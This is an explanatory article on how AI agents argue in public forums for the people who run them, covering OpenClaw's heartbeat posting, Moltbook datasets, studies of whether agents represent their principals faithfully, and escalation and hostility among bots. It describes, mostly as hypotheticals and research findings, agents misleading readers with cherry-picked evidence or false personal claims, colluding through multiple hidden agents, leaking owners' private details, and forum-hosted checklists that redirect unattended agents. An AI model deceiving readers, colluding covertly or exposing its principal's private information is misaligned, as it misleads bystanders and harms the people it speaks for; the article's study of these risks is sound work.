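# Norms for AI agents that debate other AI agents in public forums

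## What does it mean for AI agents to argue in public for different people?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read web pages, keep files and publish messages without a person approving each one. During 2026, such agents began to regularly post, reply and argue on public sites on behalf of the people who run them. Forum owners, engineers and legislators are still working out which norms should apply.

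In a hypothetical town, the council proposes a protected cycle lane along the high street that would remove forty parking spaces. Residents discuss it on the town's public forum. Ana, who cycles to work, has an agent on her laptop and tells it to argue for the lane. Ben, who owns a bakery on the street, rents an agent from a small software company and tells it he opposes the lane. The two agents exchange thirty messages in one evening, while Ana is out and Ben is asleep. Over the following week, a few hundred residents read the thread, along with two councillors who have yet to vote.

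Ana and Ben are the principals, the people the agents speak for. An operator runs an agent's software and sets its standing instructions. Ana is her own operator. Ben's operator is the company, which chose the model behind his agent and wrote instructions he may never have seen. The residents and councillors are bystanders, humans who read the exchange but whom neither agent represents. The agents address each other, but neither has a vote or a business at stake, and the people the thread can persuade are mostly the bystanders.

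A norm is any standing rule about how an agent should behave, and it can take four forms. Ana can write an instruction into her agent's files, such as never to cite a figure it has not looked up. The forum can have a rule that agents label their posts. A legislature can pass a law requiring people who run bots to disclose it. The forum's engineers can also build in a technical limit, such as three posts an hour, which holds whatever an agent's instructions are. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), a University of Passau study of one large agent forum, separates hard constraints, such as posting limits and content filters, from soft guidance, such as advice on how to vote. Software enforces hard constraints, while soft guidance reaches the agent only as text. Ana's instruction is soft in this sense because nothing in the program stops her agent from citing a number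 it made up.

### How a personal agent comes to post

In 2026, AI agents that argue in public for their owners usually run on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs continuously on the owner's computer and connects a language model of the owner's choice to chat apps, email and files. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe three main parts. The Gateway manages the connections and runs the tools, Skills are text files that each describe one capability, and the Heartbeat is a scheduler that wakes the agent at regular intervals.

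The heartbeat makes unattended posting possible. OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat* gives the default interval as thirty minutes, or an hour for some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. At each beat, the program sends the model a fixed message where a user's message would normally go. The message tells the agent to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md, if there is one, and adds, "Follow it strictly." If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a short acknowledgement, which the program discards. The documentation's examples are routine tasks for an assistant, such as scanning an inbox for urgent mail or checking a calendar.

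Moltbook, the largest forum for agents, uses this mechanism. According to the joining steps that the programmer Simon Willison recorded from its home page, the owner sends the agent a one-line message linking to Moltbook's skill file. The agent signs itself up and sends back a claim link, and the owner then posts on X to show that the agent is theirs. Zerhoudi and colleagues add that signing up takes a single request, without credentials, to Moltbook's API, the interface through which programs reach the site. A human then verifies the account by email and a post on X.

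The skill file also directs the agent to add an entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md. The entry instructs the agent to fetch the current checklist from Moltbook's server and carry it out if enough time has passed since the last visit. The interval was four hours or more in the version Willison saw, and is thirty minutes in the Passau study. Once the entry is in place, the owner doesn't need to be present while the agent periodically wakes, downloads the checklist, looks at the feed, may comment or post, records the time and stops.

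The owner's computer runs the agent, but the checklist is on the forum's server. Whoever edits that file changes what every agent that fetches it will do at its next heartbeat. An owner who read the skill file carefully at installation has not read the checklist that the agent will download next month. The skill registry ClawHub flagged this problem in *Molt Skills*, where its automated review of one Moltbook skill warned that an agent could keep taking public actions "without the user reviewing each action" and advised owners to limit the heartbeat and require approval for public posts and votes. The advice is sensible, but an owner who follows all of it no longer has an agent that posts on its own in the sense used here.

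What the agent then writes depends on the text it is given. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, inspected the OpenClaw code that assembles an agent's input and compared it with posts and comments from 47,379 Moltbook agents over 23 days. They concluded that an agent's output comes mainly from its identity files (short texts that give it a name and a character), its behavioural instructions, and whatever memory and forum text fit into its context window (the text a model can take into account at once). In their account, individual agents have no lasting social memory. If that holds for Ana's agent, it may forget by Tuesday a point it conceded to Ben's agent on Monday, unless the concession is still in the thread it rereads or in a file it keeps.

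Owners differ a great deal in how much they steer what their agents post. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Best Of Moltbook*, an owner may let the agent post about whatever it likes, name a topic, or supply text for it to post verbatim. The post argues that people can't be behind all the comments, because there are too many and they arrive too fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* recounts that one of the most prolific early posters was an agent whose owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times. On the forum, it gave its views in the role of a Muslim jurist.

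That agent had an owner, but it is doubtful that it was arguing *for* him in the way that Ana's agent argues for Ana. Zerhoudi and colleagues found nothing in Moltbook's design that gives an agent a reason to take part beyond the instruction to do so, and an agent that has not been told what to argue for has no position to defend. Moltbook is therefore very good evidence of what agents do when thousands of them share a forum, but much weaker evidence of what they do when a principal has a stake in the outcome, as Ana and Ben do.

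### Three settings

Moltbook belongs to the first setting, forums meant only for agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on January 28, 2026. It works like Reddit, with threads, votes and topic communities called submolts, except that humans are supposed to only read.

Moltbook's size depends on what one counts. The site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks, and in June its front page claimed 2.9 million, of which about 207,000 were "human-verified". *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 accounts that had posted or commented publicly by October 6, about 12 percent of the 1.5 million. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) found 183,565 in a separate crawl that ended in late July. The closeness of the two counts makes both more credible, and the small difference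 fits De Marzo and colleagues' observation that only a few tens of new agents a day now become active. They also cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which traced the 1.5 million registrations to about 17,000 humans, an average of 88 agents each.

Around the forum's launch, some 124,000 agents were active in a single week. Less than a tenth of that number are active now, though in early October agents were still adding roughly 10,000 posts a day and several times as many comments. Meta bought the site in March 2026 on undisclosed terms and hired Schlicht and the co-founder Ben Parr into its Superintelligence Labs (Cyprus Mail, *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*, 2026). In its statement, Meta referred to "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses" (Sobhan, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, 2026).

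Forums described as "only for agents" have never reliably kept people out. In February, Gal Nagli of Wiz obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on Moltbook, and he told reporters that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post (Fortune, 2026). Moltbook has since added a puzzle that language models solve faster than people do, but a person can get past it by giving it to a model. In August, the writer Howard Rheingold (2026) copied out the front page of a smaller forum, 1F916, which tells human visitors that "the walls are an invitation, not a fence" and that nothing stops them from posting by hand.

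The second setting is delegated deliberation, in which agents discuss an issue as a group, stating views and ranking proposals for people who are absent. Habermolt is one such platform. Here each agent does have someone's views to represent, and the discussion is meant to produce something a group could act on, so misreporting a view does more damage than it would in casual conversation.

In the third setting, agents enter forums that humans built for themselves. For about five months in 2026, an agent called Foma kept a blog, answered people on the social network Bluesky and commented on bug reports in other people's projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It declared itself an AI agent. Its operator ended the experiment on December 1. The farewell post, *Closing this account* (Foma, 2026), reports that people had corrected the agent more than once when it was wrong. The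 post mentions the operator throughout but never names him. Ana's and Ben's agents are also in this setting. Readers go to Moltbook to watch agents, whereas the town's residents came to their forum to talk about their high street.

### The two large Moltbook datasets

Most measurements of how agents behave toward each other in public come from Moltbook, because anyone can download its posts in bulk. The two most important collections of these posts date from the site's first weeks.

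*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merged ten public datasets into a single record of 148,335 agents, with 1.04 million posts and 3.16 million comments in 5,154 communities, covering January 27 to February 28, 2026. The record keeps the order of events, so a researcher can compare an agent's behaviour before and after, for example, its most popular post. It also includes self-descriptions for 39 percent of the agents, so a researcher can compare what those agents post with what they say they care about. The team used a language model, GPT-5.1-nano, to label emotion and conflict in the messages, so any count of hostile messages depends on that model's labels.

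The Passau corpus of Zerhoudi and colleagues is larger, with 1,312,238 posts by 120,811 authors and 6.7 million comments. The team's own crawler gathered it over 40 days, from January 27 to March 9. Because Moltbook's API returns long threads incompletely, the crawler collected 7,243 heavily discussed posts a second time, at full depth. The team trained a classifier to sort replies by whether they support a post, conflict with it or have no argumentative connection to it. It also retrieved 41 archived snapshots of Moltbook's instruction files, which let it date six changes to the instructions and compare agents' behavior before and after each one. This comparison comes closer to an experiment than anything in MoltNet.

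The two samples are not independent, because MoltNet's whole period falls inside the Passau one. When both show the same pattern, it comes largely from the same messages. Both also cover the launch, when the crowd was more than ten times its later size. Neither can reveal much about principals, because outsiders generally do not know which model, prompt, memory or tools an account uses, as Di Ciocco and colleagues note of their own crawl.

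### Four problems on the high street

The thread about the cycle lane could escalate, meaning that its hostility, volume or stakes could grow as each side responds to the other. Two neighbours arguing online eventually stop to sleep, and they may have to face each other at the bakery the next morning. Their agents don't have these limits, so overnight the thread could grow to three hundred messages and include an accusation about how Ben treats his staff, which Ana never asked anyone to make. The agents could also agree too readily, settling after ten polite messages on a compromise that neither Ana nor Ben would accept.

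Collusion is coordination between agents that is hidden from their principals or bystanders and works against them. Suppose the company behind Ben's agent also runs six others in the thread, each apparently speaking for a different shopkeeper. Residents would see seven objections to the lane, all from one set of instructions. Moltbook has an average of 88 registered agents per person, so the extra agents would evidently be easy to add. Agents on opposite sides could also collude, with Ana's agent and Ben's agent trading concessions in private and staging the rest of their quarrel in public.

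Ana's agent could also mislead readers, because she wants an advocate, and advocates choose the evidence that helps their side. It might cite a study in which injuries fell after a town built a bike lane and leave out one in which they did not. It might also falsely write, "I have cycled this street for years". Ana can dismiss her agent if it serves her badly, but a resident who believed it cannot, and may not learn that the second study exists.

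The problem of identity comes before the other three in practice, because a reader who cannot tell who is speaking cannot judge any of them. Anybody can type a disclosure such as "AI agent, posting for Ben". An agent identifier would be stronger, because it is a credential that readers or the forum can check. It would tie a message to an operator, a principal or one particular running copy of an agent. Ben might want one to show that a message came from his agent, and Ana might want one to show that her agent did not write an abusive post that appeared under its name.

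## Does an agent say what its principal would say?

Ana has told her agent to argue for the cycle lane but has told it little else. She would accept a lane that stops short of the bakery, and she cares more about the junction by the school than about the parking spaces, but she has never mentioned either. When these points come up in the thread, the agent has to guess her view, and residents will read its guess as Ana's opinion.

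The simplest standard would be that an agent should write what its principal would have written. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is both too strict and too weak. It is too strict because much of what people write doesn't affect what the group decides. For example, an agent that spells better than Ana has not misrepresented her. It is too weak because a discussion runs over several rounds, so a small difference in one message can change the replies and lead to larger differences later.

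The team, at Google DeepMind, proposed a test based on outcomes. They describe a group decision as a set of participants with preferences and a mechanism, τ, which is whatever procedure turns their contributions into a result, ω. Imagine running the procedure once with the real people and once with agents in some of their places. The measure of misrepresentation is then

max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] with the people, E[Q(ω)] with the agents )

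where Q gives each participant's payoff from the result, E is the average over many runs, and L is the size of the gap between the two sets of payoffs. A perfect representative leaves no gap under any mechanism in the class considered. A gap in either direction counts, so an agent that wins more for Ana than she could have won herself also fails the test.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea using records from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement, each person critiqued it, and the model revised it. The researchers trained two small language models to write critiques and substituted these for one person's critique or the whole group's. A separate model then predicted how much each participant would agree with the revised statement. Predicted agreement fell significantly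 when models without this training wrote the critiques, but little or not at all when the trained ones did.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The people's own opinions still went into the procedure, and no human judged the results. An outcome test could also miss poor representation, because the mediating model tended to disregard outlying critiques. One participant warned that too severe a wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model, writing in that person's place, agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. Such a bland critique could lead to much the same statement, though the person would probably object to the critique written for them. Jarrett and colleagues intended their representatives for simulations and did not advocate using them in place of people.

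Ana's thread is harder still, because a public forum has no single mechanism that determines the outcome. The outcome is whatever several hundred readers come to believe, and nobody can rerun the week with Ana writing the posts herself. Researchers have therefore measured things that are easier to observe, such as how much agents' opinions resemble each other or how satisfied the principals are.

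### Where the instructions run out

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer a simple model of how an agent fills the gaps. A person has a preference θ on some scale. The language model starts from a prior μ, its assumption about people in general. If the person reveals an amount α of what there is to know, the preference that the agent expresses is, on average,

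λ(α) · θ + (1 − λ(α)) · μ

where λ rises from 0, when the person reveals nothing, to 1, when they reveal everything. Suppose Ana's support for the lane is 90 out of 100 and the model's default is 60. If she has told the agent enough to bring λ to one half, it will argue like someone at 75.

Explaining oneself takes effort, and Chen and colleagues assume that explaining everything would take infinite effort, so no agent matches θ exactly. In a group of two where the other person reveals nothing, it is worth starting to explain only if (θ − μ)², the squared distance between a person's view and the default, exceeds a threshold that depends on how much effort explaining takes. People whose views are near the default are therefore represented decently without explaining anything, while people far from it have to explain themselves and lose the most if they don't. The model also predicts that two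 people on opposite sides of the default will reveal more than two people on the same side, who can each leave the explaining to the other.

The weighted average is an assumption, and the paper does not test it on people. It implies that agents with little relevant information about their principals should sound alike, which can be observed.

### Habermolt

Habermolt, the platform for delegated deliberation, offers a way to check whether agents say what their principals would say. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe how it works. An agent first interviews its user in a chat and saves what it learns as free text in its memory. A recurring trigger, called a heartbeat, then prompts the agent to look through the open deliberations, join those for which it judges its memory sufficient, and write an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf. The agent may also propose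 a consensus statement, and it ranks all the statements that agents have proposed. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs across all the rankings, determines the winner. Users can edit the memory, the opinion and the ranking at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. By May 2026 Habermolt had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within a deliberation were. They used software to turn each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. The 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745. When the user had first been interviewed on the topic, the average was 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is",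 although almost all of the agents had a substantial memory to draw on.

The site's own instructions may explain some of this, since they require the agent to open with a clear claim and forbid hedges such as "however". But Habermolt also admits agents that users run themselves, for example on OpenClaw, with a model and prompt they choose. The 107 opinions from these agents were just as alike, at 0.747. Low and colleagues take this as a sign that language models in general converge on such topics, though they assumed without checking that the outside agents ran on a wider range of models.

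Longer profiles didn't help either. Across 772 opinions, the correlation between the length of the stored profile and the opinion's similarity to its neighbours was +0.15, so agents with more text about their users tended to produce very slightly less distinctive opinions. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' model, because a longer profile need not cover the topic under debate. An agent can't learn Ana's views on parking from ten pages on her views about immigration and schooling. An interview on the topic supplies the missing information, which would explain why interviews made a difference and length did not. Low and colleagues add that users with long profiles may be a narrower group to begin with.

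The interview result needs some caution too, because it rests on 33 opinions. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users could not fully explain a marked gap, but nobody assigned users to interviews at random. People who give an interview about a topic may well hold unusual views on it.

Even a large, well-controlled difference in similarity would not show whether agents say what their users would say. Suppose a software fault shuffled the opinions in a deliberation, so that every agent submitted the view of somebody else's user. The site would misrepresent nearly everyone, but the average similarity would not change. Conversely, if every resident wants a safer junction, faithful opinions will be very similar. Low and colleagues call diversity an imperfect proxy for faithfulness, but this understates the problem, because the similarity score contains no information about what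 any user thinks.

The team's test of the winning statements has the same gap. Two language models judged whether each participant would feel better represented by the site's winner or by a single model's summary of the opinions. One judge chose the winner in 62 percent of its clear verdicts, and the other in about 93 percent. Both worked from the agent's profile and opinion, so if an agent got its user's view wrong, the judges treated the mistaken version as the user's own.

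Users could help answer this question by correcting their agents, but few do. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions or may never have read them.

The few complaints that users wrote are more informative. Several users toned their agents down, changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" and "always" to "generally". Others wanted the agent to add a second consideration to the single position it had taken. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government, arguing that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent rewrote the opinion to acknowledge that failure but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up. A successful correction changes the agent's future opinions but leaves its past ones as they were.

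### Asking the principal

The direct way to test whether an agent speaks for someone is to ask both the same question. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, did this with twelve people in Britain, asking about household energy. Each participant filled in a survey, which a model used to draft a description of them. The participant then spent about an hour correcting the description and testing the resulting agent on three scenarios. Later, the participant and the agent separately answered questions on five new scenarios.

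Ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But on the new scenarios, how often agents and their principals agreed on direction ranged from always to almost never. The agents never chose the neutral option, as people sometimes did, and they gave more "strong" answers, much like the overstatements that Habermolt's users corrected. On a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce, whenever the two disagreed on direction, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. People who objected were thinking of a car they might suddenly need, while their agents wrote about managing the grid. Ana's agent might similarly argue for sustainable transport in general when Ana would have talked about the junction.

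Fell attributes the gap between satisfaction and accuracy to the design process. Participants had only seen their agents answer questions when they could correct the answers, so they finished the process having seen their agents succeed. Some also preferred the agent's answer to their own and shifted their views toward it. Twelve people are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Fell notes that people's own answers on unfamiliar subjects vary between occasions, so even an ideal agent would not always match them. The study does show that a principal's satisfaction is weak evidence that the agent represents them accurately.

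### How instructions change an agent's influence

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) worked at a much larger scale in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each of their "pluralistic agents", developed at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, interviews one person and then argues for that person in a group of five. After each round of messages, a separate agent, the Policy Writer, drafts or revises a policy.

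The team began with simulated people, or personas. A language model wrote their life stories and answered the interview questions for them. In 1,000 trial deliberations, the groups wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents, and they agreed at the earliest possible round. Personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 percent of the time, and in the policy of a group they had no part in 69 percent of the time. Policies written in general terms evidently satisfied almost anyone, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

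In each of 5,947 deliberations, the group divided a fund among four priorities on a topic such as deepfakes or privacy. The researchers recorded each persona's preferred budget beforehand and defined the persona's influence as the similarity between that budget and the group's final one. Similarity is 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two budgets' percentages. If a persona wants 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent and the group settles on 40, 30, 20 and 10, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80 points.

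The experiment randomly varied six things about each agent and used models from five companies. The team then repeated it with 6,000 deliberations among Google's Gemini models only. The effect sizes below come from that repeat.

| What varied | Effect on influence, five companies' models | Size in the Gemini-only repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Message length, about 5 to 100 words | Longer messages raised it | 0.36 points per 10 words |
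| Cooperativeness, scored 1 to 10 | Less cooperative agents had more | 0.34 points per step down |
| Stating the persona's numbers | Raised it, and honest numbers beat exaggerated ones | 2.45 points honest, 2.12 exaggerated |
| Speaking order, first to fifth | Later speakers had more | 0.44 points per position |
| Emotional or analytical style, scored 1 to 10 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
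| Underlying model | Claude Opus 5 had the most, Mistral Large the least | 1.28 points between highest and lowest |

Instructions about message length and cooperativeness each had roughly half as much effect as having a representative in the group at all. In the Gemini repeat, a persona's budget scored 75.0 for similarity to its own group's result and 68.8 for similarity to the results of groups it did not belong to, a difference of 6.2 points. Going from the shortest messages to the longest added about 3.4 points, and going from the most cooperative setting to the least added about 3.1.

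The finding about exaggeration is more reassuring. Some personas told their agents to demand far more than they wanted, for example 100 percent for a priority they thought deserved 60. This worked less well than stating the true figure in the main experiment, and no better in the repeat. Stubbornness and length did help, however, and anyone can ask their agent for them. Anthis and colleagues warn that participants who discover these tactics could use them to gain undue influence. Going last also helped, perhaps because the Policy Writer drafts right after the fifth speaker, but the forum controls the speaking order.

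Influence in this sense measures how close the persona came to getting its way, which is also different from representation in Jarrett and colleagues' sense. An agent instructed to concede nothing may get more for a mild-mannered person than that person would have got alone, at the expense of the other four. Measuring faithfulness would have required runs in which the personas argued for themselves. A language model also wrote the personas, so their views may be closer to a model's defaults than real people's views are, which would make them easier to represent.

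### What people think of their representatives

The same team then ran a study with preregistered hypotheses and 746 people in the United States. Each person went through three procedures in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, the Policy Writer interviewed them and wrote a budget without any discussion.

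On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the lone writer. They also rated fairness, including whether the procedure was free of bias and upheld ethical standards. The representative scored higher than the lone writer on fairness too, and its score did not differ significantly from the score for speaking themselves.

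Anthis and colleagues report that representatives recovered 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the lone writer and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in fairness. The 68 percent matches the effect sizes from a questionnaire given after each procedure (0.26 out of 0.38). The same calculation gives 58 percent for the direct comparison on the 10-point scale and 40 percent for ratings collected during the discussions. Representatives did better than the lone writer on every measure, but the size of their advantage depends a good deal on when and how participants were asked.

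Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. Given Fell's study, these judgments are weak evidence. They also don't explain why participants still preferred to speak for themselves, since adjusting for them left the satisfaction gap almost unchanged. Comments suggest that some participants minded the loss of control, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Participants with less cooperative agents were more favorable to representation relative to direct discussion, so principals seem to like the stubbornness that also shifts budgets.

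People's own preferred budgets also moved more when they spoke in person, by an average of 15.4 points, compared with 13.9 when an agent stood in for them. The difference is modest, but it is relevant to what an absent principal would say, because Ana might have changed her mind by the end of a good argument, and her agent would have to guess that too.

The agents in this study had unusually careful instructions. They had to attribute views to the person by name, could not accept or reject a proposal on the person's behalf, and could not invent a position for someone who had given them little information. An agent on an open forum has such rules only if its owner or operator writes them.

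### Drift on an open forum

Researchers studying Moltbook have not interviewed the agents' owners, so they have compared agents' posts with the short self-descriptions on their profiles. Feng and colleagues paired descriptions with messages from random agents and set a similarity threshold that only 5 percent of these pairs exceeded. When they compared posts with their own agent's description, 5.83 percent exceeded the threshold, barely more than chance. For comments, the figure was 11.03 percent.

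Feng and colleagues found that agents' posts also matched their profiles less closely after each agent's most upvoted post. Across 9,214 agents, the average similarity to the profile fell from 0.345 before that post to 0.256 after it, and 71 percent of the agents drifted away from their descriptions. The researchers suggest that social rewards pull agents away from their stated identities.

That may be so, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of upvotes from the passage of time. Among agents active for at least a week, similarity fell anyway, from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh, on a measure that includes comments. Automated posts from a token-trading scheme also made up 57 percent of all posts in the dataset, peaking on February 9. An agent that wrote a popular post in its first days and then began minting tokens would show a steep fall in similarity even if upvotes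 had no effect. Before-and-after averages of this kind also cannot detect whether an agent yields to social pressure within an argument.

Zerhoudi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing vocabulary. On average, an agent's profile and its posts shared 2.3 percent of their combined vocabulary, and 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile's topic. Both figures are weaker evidence of a mismatch than they seem. If a profile has ten different words and the posts have five hundred, the overlap is at most 2 percent, even if every profile word appears in the posts. The examples in Moltbook's instruction files all named the community called "general", which received 63 percent of all posts.

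The profiles are a larger problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62 percent of them described the agent as related to AI or technology, and 18 percent as a helper or assistant. The owners' profiles on X used words such as "founder" and "crypto", and shared only 1.9 percent of their vocabulary with their agents' profiles. A description like "helpful AI assistant" doesn't commit the agent to a view on anything. If Ana's agent had that profile and argued well for the lane, it would count as having drifted from its persona.

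A stated persona is therefore a poor guide to a principal's views, and there is evidence that agents take on more of their owners' traits than their profiles suggest. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' X accounts and compared their writing on 43 features, including topics, moral vocabulary, mood and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the agents had no profile description. The researchers think agents pick up these traits from conversations and files in their everyday work with their owners. Some owners may also have dictated posts, which would produce the same pattern.

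This finding is compatible with the Passau team's. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared labels with labels and labels with posts, whereas Luo and colleagues compared what owners write with what their agents write. But an agent can resemble its owner without representing them. Ben's agent could share his taste for short sentences and his interest in small business and still concede the parking spaces.

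The resemblance can also compromise owners' privacy. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6 percent of the agents had revealed personal information that was not in their owners' public profiles, such as their occupations and their health or financial troubles. Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to do so. If Ana's agent has enough information about her to argue in her own terms, it may also tell the whole town about the knee operation that led her to take up cycling.

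## Do arguments between agents escalate?

Researchers looked for escalation among automated accounts long before such accounts could argue. Wikipedia's bots are scripts that volunteers write to do repetitive editing. One bot can revert, or undo, another's edit, and the other bot can then revert that change.

### Wikipedia's bots

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, counted reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, and the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The researchers acknowledged that bots edit far more than people do, and that a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts. They still described the reverts as "fights", partly because pairs of bots were more likely than pairs of humans to revert each other back and forth,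 sometimes for years.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) repeated the count with data up to 2016 and came to the opposite conclusion. Geiger and Halfaker had both edited Wikipedia for over ten years and had worked for the foundation that runs it. That experience may have inclined them to defend the site, but it also let them work out what each bot was doing. They published their data and code.

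In one alleged fight, Xqbot and DarknessBot edited a redirect, a page that forwards readers to an article under its current title. The article was about relations between Japan and the United States. When a human editor changed the punctuation in its title, Xqbot updated the redirect. Months later another editor changed the title back, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the redirect's earlier text, so it counted as a revert. But the two bots ran the same code, and each would have made the same edit in the other's place.

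Geiger and Halfaker found that 45 percent of the reverts between bots in English Wikipedia articles came from fixing redirects, and 49 percent from tidying links between language editions. They identified only 1.39 percent as fights and left 1.07 percent unclassified. In 93.2 percent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same article. The median revert undid an edit that was 138 days old.

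These results are compatible with the back-and-forth pattern in the earlier study. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots over time, whereas Geiger and Halfaker counted what each pair did on a single article. Two bots that maintain thousands of redirects will often undo each other's edits without ever having a dispute over any one page. Tsvetkova and colleagues had traced most of the reverts to bots that handled links between languages. They believed that the conflict had ended after 2013, when Wikipedia moved those links to a central database.

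A revert, in which one account undoes another's edit, is not enough to show that the two disagreed. To identify a conflict, a researcher also needs to know whether the other account responded, how soon, and what each was trying to do. Even an account's own description of its edits may be wrong. In July 2016, a bug caused CyberBot II to delete references it was supposed to repair, while its edit summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources". Another bot, AnomieBOT, kept restoring them, and the two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic.

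The conflict between the bots was real, but it hardly escalated on any one page. The bots repeated the same two edits, and the edits did not become more hostile. Agents built on language models write a new reply each time, so a conflict between them could also change in tone and subject.

### Hostility on Moltbook

Feng and colleagues looked for signs of escalation in Moltbook's first month. They defined conflict as explicit antagonism directed at another agent, which excludes negativity about a topic. Posts on Moltbook and Reddit contained conflict about equally often. Comments on Reddit were much more hostile than the posts, but there was no such increase on Moltbook.

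Hostile messages clustered. Under hostile posts, 13.7 percent of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6 percent under posts without conflict. When the first comment in a thread was hostile, 25.9 percent of later comments were too, compared with 11.1 percent when it was not. The higher baseline in the second comparison suggests that it draws on more hostile threads. Feng and colleagues conclude that conflict is contagious, but they also report that most hostile comments got no reply and that the replies they did get were mostly neutral.

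Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no conflict in their larger sample. Their classifier labeled 34.18 percent of the relations between messages as support, 1.26 percent as rephrasing and 0.01 percent as conflict. The remaining 64.55 percent had no argumentative connection. If the conflict rate holds for the roughly 639,000 pairs of messages at the top two levels of threads, only about 60 of those pairs conflict.

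The two studies measured different things. Feng and colleagues looked at whether a message attacks another agent, while the Passau classifier detected whether one message contradicts another. Ben's agent could call Ana's agent a spambot without contradicting anything she wrote, or it could contradict her claim without hostility by replying that the shop's takings fell after the last roadworks. The Passau team's toxicity labels support this explanation. The team marked 3.1 percent of posts and comments as toxic, a category that covers insults, harassment and hate speech. Toxic messages were therefore about three hundred times as common as conflict relations in the Passau data.

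The 0.01 percent figure probably also understates disagreement. The team's model was trained on human debates and social media, so it may miss disagreement that begins with praise, as language models' replies often do. It would also miss complaints about other agents' behaviour that appear in separate posts rather than replies. Feng and colleagues found 305 such posts about the token-trading scheme that was flooding the forum.

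Neither study shows that hostility spreads from one agent to another. Spread would mean that a hostile post makes agents more hostile than they would otherwise have been, and at least two other explanations fit the same numbers. Some topics attract hostility whoever posts first. Some agents are also hostile wherever they post, and a few of them post a great deal. In the Passau data, ten authors out of 30,528 produced 20.5 percent of all toxic, manipulative and malicious messages. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) found that agents who commented on a Moltbook post commented on it more than once about a fifth of the time. One agent left 1,002 comments under a single post. A hostile first comment followed by ten more from the same agent would look like hostility spreading between agents.

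In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 29.8 percent of toxic comments were under toxic posts. That share is probably much higher than it would be if toxic comments had landed at random, since only 3.1 percent of all messages were toxic. (The exact random share depends on how many comments toxic posts attract, which the team does not report.) The result therefore doesn't count against contagion, although the team thought it showed that toxicity came largely from the commenters. It agrees with the clustering that Feng and colleagues found, but neither result shows what causes the clustering. Some of it might come from the labels, which Zerhoudi's team assigned by similarity of meaning to posts with known labels. A comment on the same subject as a toxic post may therefore be labeled toxic even if its tone is milder.

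Toxicity varies with topic. In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 44,376 posts from Moltbook's first days. It labeled 73.01 percent safe and 10.44 percent toxic, meaning they contained harassment, insults or hate speech. Posts about technology were 93.11 percent safe, while posts about politics were only 39.74 percent safe and 36.86 percent toxic. If political posts also attract more hostile comments, topic alone would produce some of the clustering of those comments.

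The high figure for politics is relevant to a quarrel over a cycle lane, but it rests on 624 posts. The model agreed with human annotators on 91.86 percent of a random sample of 381 posts, but only about five of those would have been political. The Passau team later found a very similar toxic share for politics, 35.61 percent, but this is weak confirmation because their method learned its categories from Jiang and colleagues' labelled posts.

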